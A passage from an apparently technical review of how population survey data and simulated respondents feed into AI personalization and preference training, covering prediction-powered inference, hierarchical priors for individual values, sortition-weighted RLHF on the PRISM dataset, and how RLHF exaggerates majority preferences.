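Researchers have known since the first wave of studies that simulated survey answers can match human averages without matching how answers vary with people's characteristics. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate their feelings towards social groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied too little from person to person. When the researchers estimated how ratings depend on characteristics such as age and party, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the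 human data. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and much better models are now available, but matching the averages still doesn't guarantee matching these relationships.

If a simulation overstates the links between people's answers, an assistant that relies on it will infer too much from a single preference. In the earlier example, 60% of people want caution about medicine and 60% want it about politics. Suppose 45% want both. Someone who asks for caution about medicine then has a 75% chance of wanting it about politics. If simulated people follow party stereotypes so closely that 57% want both, the assistant will put that chance at 95%. Tests that check one question at a time would still give this simulation a perfect score, because both of its 60% figures are correct.

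### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Simulated answers can still be useful when a survey of real people follows. Morris and Leff suggest using them to pilot political questions when group figures aren't critical. A simulated pilot might reveal that a question is confusing before anyone pays for interviews, and the pilot's errors will show up in the human survey. However, researchers should not use a simulated pilot to decide which answer options to drop. On questions that allowed several answers, 24 of the 77 options never appeared in the simulated answers, including four that over 30% of real respondents picked.

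A more ambitious design uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference. The researcher surveys n people and also simulates an answer for each of them, then simulates answers for a much larger number N of profiles from the same population. The estimate is

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n),

where ȳ is the average human answer, f̄_n is the average simulated answer for the same n people, f̄_N is the average simulated answer for the larger group, and λ is a weight that determines how much the simulation counts.

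Suppose 50% of 400 randomly chosen people support a rule, while the simulation predicts 62% support among them and 60% in the larger group. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 62) = 48%. The simulation overstated support among the 400 people by 12 points, so the method subtracts 12 points from the 60% predicted for the larger group. Because the 400 people were chosen at random, the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulation is, since the same bias appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

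A bad simulation doesn't help either. How much precision the method adds depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and human answers to the question. With the best choice of λ and a very large N, the n people are worth n / (1 − ρ²) people in an ordinary survey. With λ fixed at 1, they are worth n / (2 − 2ρ), assuming that simulated answers vary as much as real ones:

| Correlation with real answers | Value of 400 people, best λ | Value of 400 people, λ = 1 |
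|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 417 | 250 |
| 0.43 | 491 | 351 |
| 0.80 | 1,111 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.20 is roughly that of the digital twins, and 0.80 is that of the best model in the study by Shor and colleagues. The latter figure pools all 30 questions, so the correlation within a typical question may be lower. At 0.20, thousands of simulated answers are worth 17 extra interviews, and giving them full weight would be worse than ignoring them. At 0.80, they would save many interviews, but when party and past answers predict responses to a question that well, pollsters usually already ask it.

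The method is also limited by its human sample. If the 400 people are unusually engaged in politics, the correction will move the estimate towards the opinions of engaged people. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have about 20 members in the sample, which gives a margin of error of around 22 points before any gain from the simulation. The researcher must also ask the 400 people the exact question of interest, so the method can make a survey more precise but cannot replace one. Kambhatla and colleagues instead calibrate on other questions, which requires no new interviews but has no comparable guarantee.

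### How much error a prior can tolerate

Errors matter least in a starting belief about one user, because the user's choices will correct them. If a simulation puts type A at 53% instead of 60%, the assistant's estimate after two cautious choices is 89% instead of 91%. Errors in the links between answers are more serious, because the assistant uses those links to interpret every choice.

Errors in the assumed shares also have a fairly small effect on rater weighting. In the earlier example, the weighted share of cautious choices is 0.3 + 0.5s, where s is the assumed share of type A. An error of 7 points in s changes the result by 3.5 points, and the majority flips only if s falls from 0.60 to below 0.40. A developer who weights by age or education can take those shares from a census instead of simulating them.

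When a simulated distribution is the target for the model's own answers, no later step corrects its errors. A total variation distance of 0.14 from the public means that 14% of the answers would have to change to match public opinion. That may be acceptable for a rough pilot survey, but it is not good enough for representing particular groups, since current simulations often miss their opinions by 10 points or more.

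For written rules, the acceptable error depends on how close opinion is to the developer's threshold. A simulated majority of 80% would still be a majority after an error as large as the 12.8 points on the Venezuela question, but a simulated majority of 55% might not be after an average error of 6.6 points. The developer also doesn't know in advance which kind of error a new question will produce. If a rule depends on whether a narrow majority supports it, or on what a small minority thinks, the developer needs to survey people.

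## How does a population prior help an AI system infer one person's values?

A few choices are weak evidence of a person's values, so an assistant can infer them better if it starts with an estimate of what people usually value. Kim and colleagues showed this with moral dilemmas, and newer systems apply the same idea to chatbots. The approach works less well for people who resemble few others.

### The Moral Machine

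Kim and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the car can stay on course or swerve, and each option kills one group of characters and spares another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site varied nine factors, such as the characters' age and number and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors are an opt-in sample, probably younger and keener on technology than the general public.

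Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by 18 features of the survivors, such as young, old or doctor. The utility of an outcome to person i is a weighted sum:

uᵢ(outcome) = Σₖ wᵢₖ × fₖ(outcome),

where fₖ is the number of survivors with feature k and wᵢₖ is the weight that person i gives to that feature. The probability of choosing to swerve is

P(i swerves) = 1 / (1 + e^−[uᵢ(swerve) − uᵢ(stay)]).

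This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score broken into parts. Suppose swerving saves a boy and staying on course saves an old man. If a person's weights are 1.2 for "young" and 0.4 for "old", the gap is 0.8 and the probability that they choose to swerve is 69%.

The population enters through a second level of the model:

wᵢ ~ N(w_g, Σ_g).

Each person's list of weights is a draw from a bell curve in 18 dimensions, whose centre w_g is the group's norm and whose spread is the covariance matrix Σ_g. Because the model has these two levels, statisticians call it hierarchical. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for everything unknown at once, up to a constant:

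P(w, w_g, Σ_g | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g).

The model estimates the norm from all respondents' choices and uses it to help estimate each respondent's weights. This is the partial pooling used in multilevel regression, applied to people instead of population cells. Some additional information is necessary because a respondent's 13 yes-or-no choices cannot determine 18 weights on their own.

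The covariance matrix records which weights go together, as well as how much people disagree about each feature. Kim and colleagues expect that people who place a high value on infants also place a high value on pregnant women. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If a person's weight on infants is 1 above the norm, the best estimate of their weight on pregnant women rises by 0.8, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. With no correlation, neither would change. Learning these links takes a lot of data, because a matrix for 18 features has 153 covariances. In one illustration, Kim and colleagues estimated them from 1,287 choices by 99 Danes.

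To test the model, they took each person's first 13 choices, fitted the model to eight of them and predicted the other five. They repeated this with groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. The hierarchical model's predictions became steadily more accurate as the groups grew. A version that treated each person in isolation did not improve, since other people's choices had no effect on its estimates. The hierarchical model also did better than versions that gave everybody the same weights. Because each person always supplied eight choices, the test measures the benefit of data on more people, not how quickly the model learns from somebody's first or second choice.

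### Demographics or a person's own answers

A developer could also start from a new user's age, sex or income. This would have helped very little on the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues tested six characteristics of the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves. None changed the probability of sparing a type of character by as much as 10 percentage points, and none reversed the direction of a preference.

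Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, examined a much wider range of values. Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The task is to predict which statements a person would choose on 39 questions, given information about that person or other people. The table shows accuracy for 800 people on a simplified version of the questions, most of which have two options:

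| Information about the person | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random guess | 45.4% |
| None | GPT-4o | 54.8% |
| None | Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Demographics | GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Demographics | Small model trained on other people's demographics and answers | 67.4% |
| 50 of their own statements | GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| 200 of their own statements | GPT-4o | 63.5% |
| 200 of their own statements | Small model trained on other people's answers | 73.5% |
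| 200 of their own statements | Most common answer among similar people | 73.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics are a poor substitute for a person's actual values. The GPT-4o results alone are not very good evidence for this, because demographics helped the model about as much as 50 statements did. On a version with finer answer options, demographics helped more than 200 statements did (40.7% against 35.6%). The results from the trained models are better evidence, since demographics improved on the worldwide favourite by 2.4 points, while 200 of a person's other answers improved on it by more than 8.

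Even with 200 statements about the person, GPT-4o never predicted their answers as well as the worldwide favourite, the most common answer across all respondents. The model's general knowledge was therefore less useful here than a count of real people's answers. The "similar people" method uses no language model. It finds the survey respondents who share the most answers with the person and predicts the person's other answers by a vote among them, which makes it a crude population prior.

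### Starting with a new user

Survey data of this kind do not exist for most tasks, so Agentic-Priors gets its prior from a language model. Arcanjo and colleagues use the model to estimate a user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute of travel counts as much as half a franc. The system uses these figures to set the centre of a bell curve over the user's weights, then updates the curve by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

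On seven datasets of real people's choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, Agentic-Priors was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero before any choices had been observed. The largest gain, on a dataset of London travel, is partly an artefact, because the zero-centred prior scored 21.6% there, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Agentic-Priors scored 61.9% on that dataset, and a hierarchical model fitted to other travellers' choices scored 78.3%.

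Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a developer would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. The number was between about 6 and 40 when they judged the priors by the probabilities the system gave to people's actual choices. When they judged by accuracy, it was at most about six on every dataset except beer. On three datasets, one observed choice was enough to eliminate the language model prior's advantage in accuracy over the zero-centred prior. A prior from a language model is therefore useful for the first few users of a new service, until a small survey replaces it.

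The language model also underestimated how much people differ. When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range around each figure, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from users' choices. They eventually used the same fixed spread for every weight, with no correlations. Using the spread and correlations from real survey data instead made the system learn faster on six of the seven datasets. Describing the user to the model lowered its initial accuracy on four of the seven, which fits the finding that demographics reveal little about individuals.

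In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a prior to decide what to ask. Their system, CAPE, infers preferences about the style of an answer, such as whether a user wants analogies or formal definitions. It learns which preferences go together from complete profiles of simulated users, then asks a new simulated user five questions. After each reply, it updates its estimates of all the user's preferences, including those it never asks about. In one example, a user who rejects a conversational tone gets a question about formal definitions next, while a user who likes it gets one about humour.

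Bose and colleagues score the resulting answers on a scale where 0% is an answer written without knowing the user's preferences and 100% is one written with the user's full preference profile. CAPE averaged 80.8% across medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%, although it has 8 billion parameters and CAPE has about 12,000.

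However, a system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences reached 75.5%. Most of CAPE's score comes from knowing the average, and the five questions add about 5 points. That gain depends on the correlations, because without them scores stayed near the population-average score regardless of the number of questions. Choosing the questions cleverly, instead of at random, saved about one question per user. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the gain from questions may be smaller in practice.

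### Inferring a group's opinions from a few answers

The same approach works for groups. In *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) used survey data from many groups to train a small add-on to a language model, which learned to predict some of a group's answers from the rest. It can then predict a new group's opinions from that group's answers to 15 or 20 questions, with no further training. GPO has no explicit prior, but the patterns it learns from real people's answers serve the same purpose.

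GPO matched the opinions of new American groups in OpinionQA 7.1% better than the best alternative, which fine-tuned the language model for the same task. It matched the opinions of new countries in GlobalOpinionQA 8.4% better, and fewer than ten answers were enough to improve its predictions for Nigeria. Zhao, Dang and Grover also tested GPO on individuals, using 12 of each person's answers on a topic to predict another 18, and it beat the alternatives they tested across all 15 topics. All of these questions were multiple-choice and in English, so the results don't show whether GPO could predict which long answers people would like.

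### The cost to an unusual person

Suppose that 5% of a population belong to an unusual type, and that each choice a new user makes is twice as likely under that type as under the common one. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and double with every choice. After n choices,

P(unusual type | n choices) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 19).

This is 46% after four choices and 63% after five, so the assistant needs five choices before it considers the unusual type more likely than not. The number grows slowly as the type becomes rarer:

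| Starting probability of the type | Choices needed to pass 50% | Probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 3 | 67% |
| 5% | 5 | 63% |
| 1% | 7 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 51% |
| 0% | Never | 0% |

An assistant that gave both types an even chance would recognize the unusual person after one choice. With the population prior, it needs four more choices and treats that person as typical until then, but it is right about the other 95% from the start. The prior helps on average, but the disadvantage always falls on people with unusual values.

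Five choices is also a best case, because a real person's choices do not all point the same way. Suppose people of the unusual type pick the distinctive option two-thirds of the time, and people of the common type pick it one-third of the time. Each distinctive choice then doubles the odds that the person is of the unusual type, and any other choice halves them. For an unusual person, it would take 15 choices on average for that probability to pass 50%, which is more than a whole session on the Moral Machine.

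Something similar happens in reward models that adapt to individual users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several of these models predict which of two answers a user would prefer, using a set of simulated preferences called Personal-LLM. One of them, GPO, was right 88.8% of the time for users with common preferences but only 34.0% for those with rare ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so GPO was evidently predicting the majority's preference for users who held the opposite one. An ordinary reward model that ignored who the user was did better for this minority, at 56.7%.

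As a remedy, Zhao, Ni and colleagues train a specialist reward model for each preference group, then train a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. The developer must know which group each user belongs to during training, but not afterwards. The single model scored 75.0% for the minority and 91.1% for the majority, so neither group had to end up worse off. Giving more weight to underrepresented data, a simpler fix, did nearly as well (73.3% and 90.1%). More generally, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether personalized reward models beat ordinary ones.

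### Leaving room for people the prior did not expect

A type can easily get a starting probability of zero by accident. If it makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody of that type. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' advice never to use a zero in such cases. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) describes one way to follow it, which is to add a small "pseudocount" to every option. With 1,000 respondents and five types, adding one imaginary respondent to each type gives an unobserved type a probability of about 0.1%. Ten clear choices by a person of that type would then be enough to identify it. This method works only for types that somebody has thought to list.

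The problem is worse when the list consists of earlier users. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) starts by giving every earlier user equal weight, then shifts weight towards those who would have answered as the new user does. This method doesn't require a theory of what types of user exist, but it can only describe a new user as a blend of earlier ones, so it can't accurately describe someone who resembles none of them.

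Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, keep a reserve for such people. Their system, CODuel, learns which of six teaching styles a student prefers by showing pairs of answers. Its prior is a mixture of several bell curves learned from earlier students and one very broad curve for students unlike any of them. After n students, the broad curve keeps a weight of at least

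20 / (20 + n).

This is 50% after 20 students and 5% after 380. At 5%, the earlier calculation applies to a student who fits no known pattern. But the broad curve initially gives each of two answers an even chance, so a choice favours the broad curve by two to one only if the known patterns gave that choice a probability of about 25%.

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on students role-played by a language model. On their scale, showing random pairs of styles scores 0 and always showing the student's two best scores 100. CODuel scored 44 to 48 on three sets of new students, while a version that learned each student from scratch scored 27 to 30. A rival method that learned only the population's average scored 23 on one of these sets, worse than learning from scratch, but 37 and 38 on the other two. Using the average can therefore make the results worse if the system's estimate of how much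 people differ from it is wrong. In an exploratory comparison, a single bell curve with a well-estimated spread did as well as the mixture. Replacing the prior with one narrow type increased the shortfall from the best possible score by 9% to 30%.

CODuel also stops using the population prior if the prior has not predicted earlier students' choices better than learning from scratch would have. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the prior made results 13% worse without this check and had almost no effect with it. But the check depends on average performance, so it would not protect one unusual student among twenty typical ones.

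Another option is a prior with heavier tails. A bell curve gives no value zero probability, but it falls off so steeply that it keeps pulling estimates for extreme people towards the norm. Suppose the norm for some weight is 0, the spread is 1, and a person's choices suggest a weight of 6 with an error of 1. A bell-curve prior puts the estimate at 3, and the estimate would be halfway between the two however extreme the choices were. A Cauchy prior of the same scale, which has much heavier tails, puts it at about 5.6. The drawback is that a typical person who makes a few odd choices by accident will look extreme for a while.

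The assistant can also ask the user questions. Suppose 95% of people of the unusual type would say yes to some question, and only 5% of everyone else would. One yes raises the probability that the user is of the unusual type from 5% to 50%, and a yes to a second, independent question of the same quality raises it to 95%. Answers to two good questions are therefore stronger evidence than five ordinary choices. The difficulty is knowing what to ask. CAPE picks from a list of 15 preferences relevant to the task, but current chatbots are not good at finding such questions themselves. Bose and colleagues cite a test in which leading models tried to ask about users' preferences, and 29% of these attempts led to answers that suited the user worse than a generic one.

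No one can ask a person about every situation in advance. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that population statistics are unreliable for very personal situations and useless for events with no precedent, and proposes inferring a person's values from their other values instead. For example, someone who has never encountered a scorpion still values not having one in the bedroom, because they value their health. Similarly, if a vaccination has no worth in itself, its value to a person is the reduction in risk they expect from it multiplied by how bad they think the illness is. If catching flu has a value of −10 and the person believes that a vaccine lowers the risk from 20% to 8%, the vaccination is worth 1.2 to them.

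This approach handles new situations much better than counting similar people does, although de Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, not a tested system. It also requires knowing what the person believes. And it still relies on the population prior. We expect a stranger to mind the scorpion because nearly everybody values their health.

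## How can population data enter the training of a model?

A developer can use population data to choose or weight the raters used in training so that they resemble the public. It can also train the model's own answers to follow a known opinion distribution. These methods address separate problems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats ratings as samples from a population preference, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers one answer to another. Choosing different raters changes that probability, but it does not make the trained model give each answer in the same proportion. Even with perfectly representative raters, the model may almost always give the majority's answer.

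### The PRISM dataset

To reweight raters, a developer has to know who they are, but most public sets of ratings include little information about the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues provide this information for 1,500 people born in 75 countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited the participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted chatbots to behave. Then 1,396 of them talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values and two on a controversial topic.

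Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to each opening message in no more than about 50 words. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

The dataset includes British and American samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. As a whole, it still overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

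Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people, chose each panel's highest-rated model for everyone, and measured how well that model suited the population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people picked models with better average ratings across the whole population than representative panels did, but non-white people were worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

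### Choosing raters by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use PRISM to train models on ratings from a group that resembles American adults. They borrow the method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative group.

The first step is to set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The number of panel members in each category must be within 10% of its target. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. On that panel, a category that covers 20% of adults needs 27 to 31 places. Each quota applies to only one characteristic, so a panel could have the right number of young people and of graduates but too few young graduates.

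Many panels meet the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN gives each one a probability of being drawn. It makes the lowest chance of selection that any rater faces as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same seven characteristics get the same chance. A rater's inclusion probability is the total probability of all the panels that include them:

πᵢ = Σ P(S), over all panels S that contain rater i.

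These probabilities add up to the panel size, k, because every panel has exactly k members.

Suppose the pool in the earlier example has three raters of type A and seven of type B, but the population is 60% type A. To match the population, a panel of five needs three type A raters and two type B raters. All three type A raters are on every panel, so their inclusion probability is 1. Each type B rater is on six of the 21 possible panels, or two-sevenths.

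There are two ways to train on the result. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and discards everybody else's ratings. The Soft Panel method keeps all the ratings and weights each rater by their inclusion probability. If Lᵢ(θ) is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, for a model with adjustable numbers θ, the two objectives are

L_hard(θ | S) = (1/k) × Σ Lᵢ(θ), over raters i in the panel S,

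L_soft(θ) = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ Lᵢ(θ), over all raters i.

Averaging the loss within each rater first keeps people who supplied many ratings from counting for more. In the example, the Soft Panel method counts a type A rater 3.5 times as much as a type B rater. Simple reweighting gave the same ratio earlier, so with one characteristic the method amounts to poststratifying the raters. The lottery extends this to seven characteristics without needing census figures for every combination.

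The proof that the objectives agree is short. Rater i is on the drawn panel with probability πᵢ, and contributes Lᵢ(θ)/k to the loss when they are and nothing when they are not. Their average contribution is therefore πᵢLᵢ(θ)/k. Adding these up over all raters gives

E[L_hard(θ | S)] = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ Lᵢ(θ) = L_soft(θ).

The Soft Panel loss is thus the average of the Hard Panel losses over every panel the lottery might draw. It also wastes less data. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σπᵢ)² / Σπᵢ², the ten weighted raters in the example are equivalent to seven equally weighted ones, while a Hard Panel has five.

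### Why did the Hard Panel win?

Sana and colleagues applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no earlier preference training. Besides the models trained with the two panel methods, they trained one on all the PRISM ratings without weights and another on US-Rep, PRISM's own census-matched American sample. They tested the models against 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order.

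The Hard Panel model's answer beat that of the model trained on all 1,394 raters in 61.8% of comparisons. The Soft Panel model's answer did so in 52.0%. The last column of the table shows how many of the four rival answers each model's answer beat on average:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate uses of each comparison | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
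| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All ratings, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Six ways of combining the rankings also put the Hard Panel first, but they add little independent support because they all use the same rankings.

Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness improves the model. They suggest the Hard Panel beat US-Rep because LEXIMIN protects scarce groups and treats similar raters equally. The Soft Panel uses the same lottery and so has both properties, but it barely beat the unweighted version. If representativeness were the main cause, the Soft Panel should have gained about as much as the Hard Panel.

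The proof does not rule out such a difference, because it compares the losses for one fixed model, and training produces a different model for each panel. Suppose the lottery has two equally likely panels, one that prefers the cautious answer by 60 to 40 and one that prefers the bold answer by the same margin. Soft Panel training uses an even split. A Hard Panel model is trained on one panel's majority, and could end up strongly cautious or strongly bold depending on the draw. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for their main results, so their confidence interval for the 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) reflects variation in the questions and rankings, not in who was on the panel. PRISM's data suggest that variation between panels matters, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of models.

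Repeated training on the same comparisons could also explain the result. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so smaller datasets were reused more often, and the models' order in the table matches how often their data was reused. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as those of the other models, and the order stayed the same. However, the shortened Hard Panel run still used each comparison about 12 times, compared with two for the full dataset.

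The obvious control is a panel of 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas, and trained in the same way. If it did as well as the Hard Panel, the quotas would not be the reason for the improvement. The paper mentions random baselines when it explains how to estimate inclusion probabilities, but reports no result for one in the main text or appendix.

It is also unclear whom the panel represents, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States and 27 were in Britain. Yet it beat the American sample in 57.6% of comparisons on a test of American principles, which is odd if the test measures closeness to American opinion. The judge, GPT-5.2, may have ranked answers partly by how clear and fluent they were. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but that doesn't show that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way.

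The best estimate of the effect of reweighting is therefore the Soft Panel's 52.0%, slightly above an even 50%. But this figure also reflects a second change, because the Soft Panel method gave people equal weight regardless of how many ratings they supplied, while the unweighted version did not. A stronger effect may require better information than demographics. In the dissertation on pluralistic alignment, Sorensen clusters raters using descriptions of their values, inferred from their earlier judgements. These clusters predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

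### How preference training exaggerates a majority

Even if a developer chooses its raters well and its reward model correctly reflects that 60% of the public prefer the cautious answer, the trained model will usually not give that answer 60% of the time.

Standard RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

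π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and r(y) is the reward.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the cautious answer are

e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

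With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is 98.3%. The table also shows a narrower majority and a reference model that favours the bold answer:

| KL penalty (β) | 60–40 split, even reference | 51–49 split, even reference | 60–40 split, reference gives the cautious answer 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
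| 1 | 60% | 51% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. At β = 0.1, the 60–40 split has the same effect on training as ten independent pieces of evidence that the cautious answer is right, each favouring it by 1.5 to 1. That would make sense if the raters were judging a fact and some were mistaken, but not if they want different things.

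DPO has the same solution, and Sana and colleagues used it with β = 0.1. In the earlier example, reweighting the raters raised the cautious answer's share from 45% to 60%. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, then at β = 0.1 this reweighting would raise the model's rate of cautious answers from 12% to 98%. Correcting the raters can thus reverse a model's behaviour when it changes which side has the majority, but may have almost no visible effect when the majority stays the same.

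These figures could explain why text-davinci-003 was nearly certain on most survey questions, although they describe the endpoint of training and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this collapse particularly affects groups underrepresented in the ratings.

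Setting β to 1 is not enough to prevent this. In the table's last column, 60% of people prefer the cautious answer, but the model gives it only 27% of the time because the reference model rarely did. Real reference models can be much more lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues had a Llama model write two answers to the same prompt, it usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability shrinks with every word.

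### Training towards the whole distribution

One remedy, from Xiao and colleagues, is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −ln π(y), so that the model maximizes the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The solution is π(y) ∝ e^r(y), which turns a 60–40 split in preferences into a 60–40 split in answers, regardless of the reference model. Applied to all possible text, this rule produces too much nonsense, so they use it only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

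The KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. The match was still far from exact, and it was measured against the reward model rather than a population. The number of ways to word an answer also affects the result. Suppose two phrasings of the cautious answer are each preferred to a single bold answer by 60 to 40. The three answers then get shares in the ratio 1.5 : 1.5 : 1, so the model is cautious 75% of the time.

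Another approach trains the model on people's answers instead of a reward. If 60% of the examples are cautious and the model gives the cautious answer with probability p, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when p = 0.6, so training does not reward the model for exaggerating the majority. Fine-tuning on survey results, described earlier, works for the same reason.

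*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a much wider range of material. Its dataset contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chatbot ratings and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several inputs and outputs in random order, often from one person. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output it has only the description, so it must spread its probability over all the outputs that fit it. For later outputs it can adjust to the examples it has seen, much as an assistant updates a population prior with a user's choices.

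They tested three models on seven datasets that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for GlobalOpinionQA, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which lower is better:

| Model | Before any tuning | After the developer's usual tuning | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

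Across all the datasets, the usual tuning worsened the match in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning improved on the untuned model in ten, made no significant difference in ten and did worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary chatbots therefore comes from avoiding the damage that the usual tuning does. Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability on valid answers from about half in untuned models to over 90%.

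But these models are worse chatbots. They generally score below the developers' own tuned versions on standard tests of ability, and often ignore instructions such as "in five words". Jo found a similar problem on a smaller scale when training on the very short answers of *Family Feud* made a model worse at writing stories and jokes. Jo also found that fine-tuning on OpinionQA matched opinion better than adjusting the spread of the model's probabilities afterwards, and that some of the improvement carried over to new topics.

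*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict World Values Survey respondents' answers from 11 characteristics, such as country, age, religion and occupation. The model reasons about how these might affect a person's values, then picks an answer. It gets a reward only if its answer exactly matches the respondent's.

A reward for exact matches encourages the model to always give the most likely answer. If 60% of people with some profile say yes, a model that always says yes earns the reward 60% of the time, while one that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time earns it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by discarding a question for any profile whose members disagree about it. They describe the remaining data as "high-consensus", but only about a third of the samples come from respondents who share a profile with someone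 else. The rest count as unanimous because each profile has only one respondent.

With this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted 48.6% of answers for new profiles, about the same as GPT-4o's 48.5%. Its answer distribution was also slightly closer to the real one, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.132 against 0.142. Variety across profiles can produce a realistic overall distribution even if the model gives each profile only one answer. But the test profiles came from the same filtered data as the training profiles, so the test left out the same disagreements. On unseen questions about other values, accuracy improved, but the match with the distribution got slightly worse for the two larger models.

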